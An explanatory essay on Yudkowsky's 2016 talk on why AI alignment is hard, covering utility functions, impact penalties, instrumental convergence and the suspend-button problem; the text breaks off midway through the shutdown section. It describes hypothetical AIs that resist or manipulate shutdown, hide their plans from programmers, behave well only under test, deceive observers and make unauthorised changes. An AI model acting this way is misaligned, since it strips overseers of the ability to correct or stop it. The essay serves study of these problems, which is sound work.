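# Yudkowsky's 2016 Stanford talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start"

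## What was the talk, and why does it begin with utility functions?

"AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start" is a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. It is about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and why that should be hard when the system makes better decisions than people do. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded group in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of machines smarter than humans. Even *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacks his arguments, calls him the AI safety community's "central figure".

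Yudkowsky gave the talk in Stanford's Symbolic Systems Distinguished Speaker series. Bay Area Science's events listing, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), preserves the abstract. The abstract's test case was whether you could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to put one strawberry on a plate safely, if you could formally specify its preferences. The talk itself used a cauldron of water instead of a strawberry.

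*The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a page of notes and references, links to the full video of the talk, the slides, and a near-complete transcript that includes the questions and answers. MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), posted on the institute's blog on 28 December 2016, is an abridged transcript with some of the slides but without the question session.

The talk has four parts. Yudkowsky first argues that we should describe advanced agents by utility functions, and tries one out on the robot with the cauldron. He next takes up three narrower problems: how to limit a robot's side effects, how to give it an off switch, and how to keep its goals stable while it rewrites its own code. He then explains why he expects alignment to be difficult, using comparisons with rockets, space probes and cryptography, and a fable about an AI built to produce smiles. He closes by surveying current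 research and suggesting where a newcomer might apply.

### Asimov's laws and expected utility

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky starts with what he calls the classic first stab at the problem, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

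The problem is that each law takes absolute priority over the next. Every course of action carries some tiny chance that a person comes to harm, so a robot that took the First Law literally would spend all its effort reducing that chance and never follow its orders. Yudkowsky credits this observation to Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell. They write there that nobody wants a robot to stop people from crossing the street just because an accident is possible.

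What the laws lack is a rate of exchange between risk and benefit. A utility function supplies one: it is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure what will follow from an action *a* multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

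In the slides for *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) has the robot calculate the expected utility of every available action and take the action with the highest one. To use made-up numbers, suppose that crossing the street safely is worth 1, staying on the kerb 0, and an injury −100,000. If the chance of injury is one in a million, crossing has an expected utility of about 0.9, so the robot lets the pedestrian cross. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected utility is about −9, so the robot steps in.

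### Losing money in circles

A utility function would be useful, but we still need a reason to expect an advanced AI to have one. Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, his longer written treatment on Arbital, with much the same doubt, asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. He answers with a coherence argument, which holds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into sure losses.

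A traveller might prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, she pays $50 for a ride to San Francisco, $50 for one to San Jose, and $50 for one back to Berkeley. She is then $150 poorer and would pay to repeat the trip. No utility function describes her preferences, because it would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose.

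Yudkowsky's next case is a hospital administrator with $1.2 million to spend. A liver transplant for a sick child costs $1 million, upkeep of an MRI scanner costs $500,000, and an anaesthetic monitor costs $400,000. If no rearrangement of the spending would save more lives, an observer can find a figure X such that the hospital bought everything that cost less than X per life saved and nothing that cost more. This is true even if the administrator cares only about lives and has never thought of X. Yudkowsky mentions a psychology experiment in which many subjects were angry that an administrator would even weigh the transplant against other spending. He points out that people who forbid the comparison also forbid using the money to save as many lives as possible.

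The third example adds probability. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). But when both probabilities are halved, most people prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). In his slides, Yudkowsky calls this pattern by its usual name, the Allais paradox.

Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1. Someone who picks 1A must then give $1 million a utility above 0.9. Someone who picks 2B must give it a utility below 0.9, because half of that utility must be less than 0.45. No utility for $1 million is therefore consistent with picking both 1A and 2B.

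To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky notes that the second game is the first game behind a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, you play the first game, and if it lands tails, you get nothing. A switch decides whether you will play for A or for B, and it starts at A. Before the flip you face 2A against 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands heads, you face 1A against 1B, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If the coin lands tails, you have spent one cent and get nothing.

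The money pump works only on someone who does not look ahead. A person who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first and would leave the switch at A. But in this game, at least, she would then be acting as someone with a utility function would.

Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that agents advanced enough to no longer make these mistakes "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". He uses this conclusion to justify discussing future AI in terms of utility rather than a particular training method from 2016.

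### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

Whether the traveller has lost anything depends on what counts as an outcome. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, returned to the three-cities example and pointed out that an agent may value whole histories rather than the place where it ends up. If the traveller likes going in circles, her $150 bought what she wanted. Such preferences need not be strange. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. Nobody could tell whether she had succeeded from the state of the world at a single moment, and no coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about such states.

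Rohin Shah had already shown, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), how to fit a utility function to any agent. The function assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after a given history and 0 to anything else. Even a robot that only twitches maximises the function constructed for it. In this sense, every agent "behaves as if it had a utility function", so we can't use that description to predict what an agent will do or to conclude that it has goals.

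Suppose, then, that we fix the outcomes in advance, as places, say, or sums of money. The claim now has content, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved it, and he lists Yudkowsky's talk among the works that make the mistake. The result people usually have in mind is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. By that theorem, an agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

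- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers. (The customer with the two pennies breaks this one.)
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other such gamble is worse.

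Sure losses are not part of the theorem. Showing that an agent who violates one of its conditions can lose money requires a separate argument, which Thornley thinks fails for the completeness condition.

His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make you choose that pile. But the dollar may well make no difference. In that case your preferences have a gap, which makes them incomplete.

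A dealer might try to exploit this gap. You hold the egg, and he offers you the album for it. You may accept, since you do not prefer the egg. He then offers you the egg back, minus a dollar, and you may accept again, since you do not prefer the album. That would leave you with something strictly worse than what you started with. Thornley answers that nothing compels you to make the second trade. You can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, you would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your own later choices, this policy protects you from every money pump of this kind and never makes you act against a preference. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without having a utility function.

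Shah replied in the comments under Thornley's post with a small theorem about an agent that attaches a price to every possible swap. If no round of swaps can drain the agent's money, then it cannot be willing to pay to go from X to Y, and from Y to Z, and still be willing to go from Z to X for nothing. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it only rules out going in circles, as in the three cities example, and falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the facts but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated. Bales (2023), a philosopher, examines the argument from exploitation at greater length in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* He also finds that it fails, but thinks its failure teaches us something about how to model advanced AI.

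The best reply looks at how advanced agents are produced instead of relying on theorems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes this side against Shah and argues that agents come under pressure to become coherent. Developers often train an AI system by scoring the results of its actions and reinforcing whatever scored well. A system that wasted its budget going round in circles would score badly, and training would tend to remove the habit, even if Shah's recipe fitted it. Scoring may also close gaps in the system's preferences, because numerical scores rank any two results or make them equal. Human ratings push in the same direction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want safe agents to have incomplete preferences, and they complain that developers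 usually make raters pick one of two answers and give them no way to record that they cannot compare the two.

This is a good reply to Ngo and Shah, but a weaker one to Thornley. His agent loses nothing by having gaps in its preferences, so the only pressure to close them comes from the scoring in training, and a system trained on a complete ranking need not end up with one of its own. The reply also makes the talk's opening step depend on how people build AI, which is an empirical matter and could change. That leaves the conditional claim that if an agent cares about results and can rank them all, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will have goals, and objects only to using coherence in their place.

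### Solving the problem with an unlimited computer

In 2016 nobody could build the agents Yudkowsky was discussing, so he needed a way to tell progress from vague argument without building them. His test is to imagine a computer with any finite amount of time and memory you like, and ask whether you would know what program to write.

Yudkowsky illustrates it with the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton that had a human player hidden inside. In an 1836 essay, "Maelzel's Chess-Player", Edgar Allan Poe argued that it had to be a fraud. He reasoned that the steps of a calculation follow in a fixed order from its starting data, whereas in chess the opponent makes a free choice at every move. Poe thought it could be proved mathematically that no machine could cope with that. He was wrong about machines, but Yudkowsky credits him with identifying the hard part, which is the number of replies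 that branch out from each move.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess, and mentioned in passing how a computer with unlimited processing power could play perfectly. It would follow every line of play to the end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves. It took another 47 years of hard work on speed and approximation before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but after Shannon people knew what they were trying to approximate. Yudkowsky says that if you cannot write the program even for an unlimited computer, you are confused about the task itself.

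By this standard, research on general intelligence was ahead of research on alignment. Marcus Hutter had already shown how to build a general intelligence with unlimited computing power, using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky said nobody could write the program for a friendly one, even with that much computing power. He also saw a practical benefit in the exercise, because colleagues can refute a proposal that is simple enough to write on a whiteboard.

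Yudkowsky's example is an agent that can rewrite itself. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he knows what it does and doesn't want murders to happen. An agent with utility function U should likewise choose only new code that also pursues U. No coherence theorem requires this, as Ngo notes, but he still expects it of capable agents, because the better an agent is at pursuing its current utility function, the more it stands to lose by changing it.

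Given the unlimited computer, such an agent is easy to write down for noughts and crosses. Before the program swaps in a successor, it runs through every possible game and checks that the successor always plays perfectly. Yudkowsky calls this cheating, because the old program has to work out the successor's response to every position. The successor can therefore contain nothing that the old program could not compute for itself, and it has to be far simpler than the old program. An agent building a smarter successor cannot check it this way. Similarly, you cannot predict each of Deep Blue's moves unless you play as well as Deep Blue, but you can still predict that it will beat you. Yudkowsky calls being confident of the result without knowing the moves Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that improves itself would have to trust its successor in the same way, without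 predicting each of its actions.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote up the first attempt to formalise that trust, which ran into a barrier in logic. If the successor acts on whatever it can prove, the first agent has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true before approving it. Martin Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of the relevant kind can establish this in general about a system as strong as itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues then showed that probabilities do better than certainties here, because a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can describe its own assignments to within any margin of error above zero.

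## Why would a robot told to fill a cauldron flood the room?

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice who is tired of fetching water enchants a broom to do it for him. The broom fetches water until the floor is flooded, and the apprentice discovers he does not know the spell to stop it. Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), which Yudkowsky used to illustrate his talk.

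Others had already applied the story to machines. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used it to warn that a machine may work so fast that people learn too late when to turn it off. In his industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, came closer to Yudkowsky's use of the story. He wrote that if a goal mentions only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the lamp and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

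### Two faults in a harmless-looking goal

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky gives the robot this utility function:

U(robot) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if the cauldron is empty

The robot's utility function looks much safer than Asimov's First Law because it concerns only one cauldron, while the First Law would make a robot responsible for every human being everywhere. The function assigns 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one most likely to leave the cauldron full.

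Yudkowsky's first difficulty is that the function leaves out everything else we care about. In MIRI's slides, a person's utility function also has 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, but it goes on: −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". (The transcript has lost the minus signs, so that flooding and death appear to be good things.)

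The omission matters only when the robot can do more than leave the cauldron full or empty, because both functions score full higher than empty. The robot's function gives a full cauldron 1 whether the room is dry or flooded. A person's function also gives it 1 in a dry room but, if the points add up, −9 in a flooded one. Wiener had worried about the same gap in a machine that learned to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

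The other difficulty is that no amount of effort is enough. A robot can't be certain that the cauldron is full, since its sensor may be faulty or the cauldron may leak. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one bucket gives a 0.99 chance of a full cauldron and that each further bucket removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The last column of the table subtracts 0.001 from the robot's score for each bucket, to illustrate a remedy that Yudkowsky considers next.

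| Buckets | Chance of "full" | Gain from the last bucket | Expected utility at 0.001 a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9969 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99599 |

Without the penalty, every extra bucket raises the robot's expected utility by making the cauldron slightly more likely to be full. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing in the robot's utility function outweighs them. Yudkowsky imagines a robot with galaxy-scale technology dumping huge volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny increase in that probability. He admits that arguing from a film is a fallacy, but his argument rests on the utility function and would hold without the film.

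The room floods only if both faults are present. If the function had included −10 for a flood, a third bucket that raised the chance of flooding by one in a thousand would have lowered expected utility by 0.01 and raised it by only 0.0009, so the robot would have stopped at two. A robot that needed only a 99% chance of a full cauldron would have stopped after one bucket, even if the function left out the flood.

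Neither repair extends easily to other tasks. Flooding is only one possible side effect, and nobody can list them all. A robot that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success may also pick a ruinous one, because the rule doesn't favour modest plans. The reading list that Yudkowsky published with the talk includes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" (2016), agents that choose at random from the higher-scoring actions in an ordinary set and so seldom choose a bizarre one. Researchers call this kind of work mild optimisation, and it has stayed small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field, lists four outputs for it that year, against 57 for attempts to make current models misbehave.

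### Charging the robot for side effects

The remedy that Yudkowsky examines is an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the utility function to discourage side effects:

U(robot) = 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full, 0 − Impact if it is empty

If each bucket carries an impact penalty of 0.001, the robot pours the second bucket, which gains 0.009, and stops before the third, which would gain only 0.0009. Making the penalty ten times larger or smaller moves the stopping point by only one bucket.

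Limiting an AI's impact is appealing because nobody has to list everything that could go wrong. *Low impact*, the Arbital page that the talk cites, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. A low-impact AI should not do this with self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the last car is painted, even if nobody thought of nanotechnology beforehand, because that would change the world much more than the job requires.

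Counting buckets was easy only because we had already decided what to count. A robot that diverted a river into the workshop would use no buckets. We need a general measure, and in *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) set out two requirements for one. It must register every change that a person might care about, so that no action rated "low-impact" could destroy a lot of value. It must also not raise so many false alarms that every plan counts as high-impact.

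The talk's first attempt at measuring impact breaks the rule about false alarms. The robot models the world as a network of variables, with links showing which affect which, and its impact is the number of variables its action disturbs. This works in a simple model, since carrying a bucket changes a few variables and flooding the room changes many. But the measure fails once the robot learns Newton's law of gravitation, because every particle it moves pulls slightly on every other particle its influence can reach. Yudkowsky pointed out that his own hand was accelerating the moon. Every action now disturbs everything and carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which action the robot prefers, and it goes back to pouring.

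Size ought to matter, then, so the next attempt measures how far things move. Yudkowsky marks out one action, written ∅, as "do nothing". For each variable *i*, the robot compares the value after action *a* with the value it would have had after doing nothing, and adds up the differences:

Impact(*a*) = Σ ‖*xᵢ*(*a*) − *xᵢ*(∅)‖

Gravity is no longer a problem, because a tiny pull on the moon adds only a tiny penalty. Yudkowsky gave his audience 15 seconds to think of what else might go wrong, then offered three answers.

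If an AI is penalized for its impact on the world, curing a patient's cancer adds to the penalty, because the patient would otherwise have died. The AI can reduce the penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway, which Yudkowsky calls "offsets" in his slides. This works because the penalty formula counts good and bad consequences alike.

Chaotic systems create a different loophole. If any small disturbance completely changes next year's weather, the air molecules will end up in different places whatever the AI does. Rearranging them on purpose adds little to the penalty, so the AI has little reason not to take the carbon dioxide out of the air and build something with it.

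Yudkowsky's last answer is that the AI may try to make everything within its reach look as though it had done nothing. People who notice that the cauldron is full will behave differently, which also changes the world. An AI could keep that change small by deceiving them.

Later researchers changed what they compared but mostly kept the comparison with doing nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Attainable utility preservation, a well-known method, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that substantially change how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list its limits: the agent has to compute the best it could do on every extra goal, nobody has a principled way to set the size of the penalty, and the method doesn't guarantee how often harm occurs. They replace the extra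 goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the penalty after each observed failure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because the agent's whole surroundings must be observable.

Developers of language-model agents mostly ask for low impact through written instructions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Researchers can test compliance without defining impact if they specify what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks this way and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Many of these changes came from models guessing at what an ambiguous request meant, but even when the request was clear, 4.1%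 of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

### Why other goals run into the same trouble

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent robot may understand perfectly well that nobody wants a flood and still have no reason to act on that knowledge. The underlying claim, which he calls goal orthogonality, is that for any utility function an agent can evaluate, there can be an agent that pursues it with arbitrarily good decisions. A planner predicts what each action would lead to and scores the results. If you change the scoring from counting paperclips to counting diamonds, the prediction works as well as before.

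This is a claim about which machines are possible. It implies that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine benevolent, but we can't use it to predict which goals a given way of building AI will produce. Yudkowsky needs only the first point, because he wants to show that somebody has to do the work of alignment.

The companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A trip to Toronto and a trip to Tokyo both start with an Uber to the airport. Similarly, an AI can make more paperclips or more diamonds by getting more resources and computing power, improving its own thinking, building other agents with the same goal, and avoiding being shut off. Yudkowsky stresses that the AI pursues these things only because they help it reach its goal, just as the traveller takes an Uber only to get to the airport.

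His distinction between means and ends matters to anyone trying to forbid such behaviour. One OpenAI rule bars its models from adopting self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources as goals, and lets them consider these only as a means to following instructions. An AI that gathered computing power to finish its assigned task could arguably comply with that rule. Elsewhere, OpenAI closes much of this gap by prohibiting resource acquisition and self-modification unless someone has explicitly authorised them.

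### The AI that made people smile

Yudkowsky tells a fable to explain why careful programmers might still fail. He based it on a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, and he does not present it as what is most likely to happen.

Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by making the people around it happy, and everyone is pleased. The programmers make it smarter, and it proposes injecting people with heroin. They add a penalty for administering drugs, and it seems to work well again. After another upgrade, it plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By now it also understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would edit its utility function if they knew its plan, which would mean fewer smiles. So it keeps its behaviour reassuring. Then it learns to improve its own code, or Google buys the company and adds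 100,000 processors. The AI works out how proteins fold, uses them to build microscopic machinery, and no longer needs anyone's approval.

The AI's final result illustrates *edge instantiation*, the tendency of an agent that optimises hard enough to end up at an extreme. Smaller smiles leave material for more smiles, so the best plan may be to cover every galaxy within reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Russell's point about the variables that a goal leaves out applies here, because the programmers never specified the size of a smile or that it should belong to somebody. The AI is pursuing the goal it was given, without misunderstanding it or playing a joke on the programmers.

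Programmers may not foresee how an AI will maximize the goal they give it, a problem Yudkowsky calls *unforeseen instantiation*. His example is a real exchange with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-modifying AI, who had proposed giving AIs the goal of compressing the data they observe, arguing that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would score higher by building a machine that produces a long stream of encrypted ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks random until the key allows it to be compressed into something very short. Schmidhuber had thought of activities he valued that compress data. People looking for the maximum of a function tend to overlook options that seem silly or worthless to them, but the AI does not.

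Programmers can't rely on testing an AI before they trust it, because an AI can pass its tests and still do harm later, as the smile-maker did. Yudkowsky calls this a *context disaster*. While an AI is weak and has few options, the one that best meets its goal is good for people, but that stops being true when the AI grows stronger and has more options. He compares this to drawing white and black balls from one barrel, which teaches you nothing about the green balls in the barrel next to it, however many you draw. The impact measure that failed because of gravity is a smaller example, since it worked until the robot understood physics better. And once an AI can predict how its programmers will react, it may behave well in a test as part of its plan.

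When programmers add a penalty to block an AI's best plan, the next best is often a similar plan that the penalty's wording just fails to cover. For example, a ban on administering drugs doesn't cover making the brain produce its own opiates. Yudkowsky calls such a plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Each such patch makes the AI look safe at its current level of intelligence, so people who want a working product today have a reason to keep patching. But Yudkowsky expects a utility function with five patches to "blow up" when the AI becomes smarter.

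### Rockets, space probes and cryptography

How much of this you believe depends on how capable you expect AI to become. An AI that never reaches human level may never work out that its programmers could edit its goals, and one that never surpasses people will not become too clever to switch off. If progress is slow, there will be warnings. Yudkowsky noted that most people dispute that progress will be fast, but he thought most of the disasters could happen even if it is slow. He was confident that AI would reach and surpass human level, partly because the brain is slow hardware, with signals that travel at about a millionth of the speed of light.

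Yudkowsky compares the engineering problem to three others. One is rocketry, where huge stress breaks parts that would hold in an ordinary machine. Similarly, running an algorithm at a level above human intelligence may break parts that work well enough when a robot is staggering across a room.

Engineers can design a space probe to accept new software from the ground, since it may be out of reach when it fails. But if the fault is in the part that receives the software, they can't repair the probe. An AI that prevents people from correcting it would have the same problem, because people couldn't fix its faults either.

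The comparison with cryptography is looser, and Yudkowsky says only that alignment is "sort of like" it. A cryptographer faces an intelligent opponent looking for weaknesses. An AI may search for ways around its safeguards too, but only if it has gone wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that programmers should not build a system that looks for ways to defeat them, even if they expect it to find none. In his view, a design that would be dangerous if the AI suddenly became all-powerful is already running a search that it shouldn't be running.

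Yudkowsky advised treating alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe" and starting early. He observed that when a textbook prints an equation and then a slightly modified version, the modification may have taken ten years to work out.

These comparisons add no evidence that the AI will behave like the one in the fable. That depends on the earlier steps, several of which assume an agent that maximises a fixed goal. Only a maximiser keeps pouring to gain another 0.00009. Edge instantiation requires something close to a maximiser, because a system that settles for an ordinary way of producing smiles would never reach the molecular ones. The AI that hides its plans from its programmers also needs a lasting goal, because without one it would lose nothing by letting them edit it.

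Other steps in the argument don't require a maximiser. An office assistant whose instructions left something out can forward the wrong email without maximising anything. A context disaster can happen to any system that people test under one set of conditions and use under another. Going round a patch takes some kind of search, but that search may happen in training, which can reward behaviour that just escapes a penalty even if the finished system does no searching. Instrumental convergence requires a system that plans towards a result. Any such system has some reason to stay switched on until it achieves the result, and how far it will go to stay on depends on how hard it pursues that result.

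## Why is it hard to give the robot a suspend button?

In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse chops up the broom with an axe as the water rises, but the splinters grow into new brooms that carry more buckets of water and worsen the flood. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky treats the axe as an improvised off switch and the new brooms as copies that the first broom built so that the cauldron would stay full whatever happened to the original. In the film, though, the brooms multiply only because Mickey chops, so the scene illustrates Yudkowsky's claim but isn't evidence for it.

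A robot could build copies of itself without an instinct to reproduce, because a spare robot, like an extra bucket, makes a full cauldron slightly more likely. Staying switched on has the same effect.

Yudkowsky calls the robot's off switch a suspend button, which sounds less harsh because pressing it makes the robot stop and save its state to disk. Other authors call it a "shutdown button". The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that stops when someone presses the button and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the press. It is a small case of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to cooperate when its makers correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a colleague set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at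 least reports them, and builds only agents that are also corrigible. They chose the button because it is simple enough to analyse with formulas, and did not expect anyone to fit buttons to real machines in this way.

The robot's goal has to include stopping, because an off switch that programmers add to its code without changing its goal fails once the robot can rewrite itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a robot still looking for ways to fill the cauldron has a reason to delete the shutdown code if it correctly predicts that the code will leave the cauldron empty.

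### A goal that changes with the button

Yudkowsky's first attempt gives the robot one goal while the button is OFF and another once it is ON:

U(robot) = 1 if the button is OFF and the cauldron is full
U(robot) = 1 if the button is ON and the robot has suspended itself
U(robot) = 0 otherwise

This assumes that we can define suspension, which Yudkowsky said nobody could yet do. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it gives up control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

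Even with a perfect definition, the robot has a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.1, the robot otherwise fills the cauldron with probability 0.9, and it can always suspend itself. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. Forcing a press is worth 1, because suspending itself is easier for the robot than filling the cauldron. The robot therefore presses its own button. If it can't reach the button, it may alarm the programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues warn that this could mean deliberately causing harm.

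Making suspension less attractive creates the opposite problem by giving the robot a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If suspension is worth only 0.5, leaving the button alone is worth 0.86, while jamming it is worth 0.9. The robot would jam the button even if doing so reduced its chance of filling the cauldron to 0.87.

Valuing suspension at exactly 0.9 would remove both incentives, but only while the robot's chance of success stayed the same. If it found a better bucket and its chance of success rose to 0.95, it would again gain by jamming the button. The value of suspension therefore has to change with the value of whatever else the robot could achieve.

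### Making the robot indifferent

Utility indifference is a way to keep a robot from interfering with its suspend button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. But if it valued the explosion as highly as its own success, it would have no reason to take control of either.

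Armstrong proposed tying the explosion to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement. If the event goes one way, the programmers subtract from the AI's utility what it expected to get in that case and add what it expected in the other. Both cases then have the same expected utility, and nobody has to understand the AI's goal. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability would stay constant. He warned that indifference might not survive in an AI that improves itself.

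The talk applies his correction to a button, which a robot can influence:

U(switch) = U(normal) if the button is OFF
U(switch) = U(suspend) + θ if the button is ON
θ = max E[U(normal)] − max E[U(suspend)]

θ is the most the robot can expect from its normal goal minus the most it can expect from suspending itself. Adding θ to every outcome after a press doesn't change which of them the robot prefers, so it still suspends itself if it can. But the most it can expect in total is now the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

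Recalculating θ after the robot's first action causes the problem. Soares and colleagues do this, and Yudkowsky's explanation requires it. Suppose the robot can mend its bucket with the wire from its button, which would raise its chance of filling the cauldron from 0.90 to 0.91. If it does, people can still press the button, but nothing will happen.

| | Keeps the button | Takes the wire |
|---|---|---|
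| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Suspend goal, if somebody presses | 1 | 0 |
| θ | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Suspend goal plus θ | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Expected utility | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The robot takes the wire. After a press, being unable to suspend itself should lower its score by a whole point, but θ rises to offset the loss. If the programmers had fixed θ at −0.10 in advance, taking the wire would have been worth only about 0.81, and the robot would not have taken it. But then a better bucket would have given the robot a reason to jam the button, as before.

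*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. You split $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin flip decides which one you get. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. You put all your money in the red box, because anything you put in the blue one is wasted. Similarly, the robot puts all its effort into the case where nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the button is pressed, the robot acts exactly as if it believed the button would never be pressed. For example, such an agent writing software for construction machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button.

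An agent acting on that belief may even behave as if it could control a coin toss. Suppose it gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could also build an arm that presses the agent's button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which makes the unpressed case worth 10, and θ would raise the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it values doing so at 10 rather than 5. Soares and colleagues note that a later version of Armstrong's method preserves the shutdown behaviour but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

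### A plan that causes the press it expects

Yudkowsky's third attempt drops θ. While the robot compares plans, it treats the chance of a press as a fixed number, so it sees nothing to gain by changing that chance. The number must also be correct for the plan it ends up choosing. In symbols, the robot looks for a policy π₀, a complete plan of action, that does at least as well as any other policy π on this score:

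E[U(normal) | π, OFF] × P(OFF | π₀) + E[U(suspend) | π, ON] × P(ON | π₀)

MIRI's transcript swaps ON and OFF in this formula, so as written it would reward the robot for filling the cauldron after the button is pressed. Arbital has them in the right places and credits the idea to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor.

Often no such policy exists. Suppose the robot can pour fast or carefully. Pouring fast always fills the cauldron, but the robot then can't suspend itself safely, and it alarms people so much that they press the button half the time. Pouring carefully fills the cauldron with probability 0.8, always allows a safe suspension, and leads people to press the button one time in ten.

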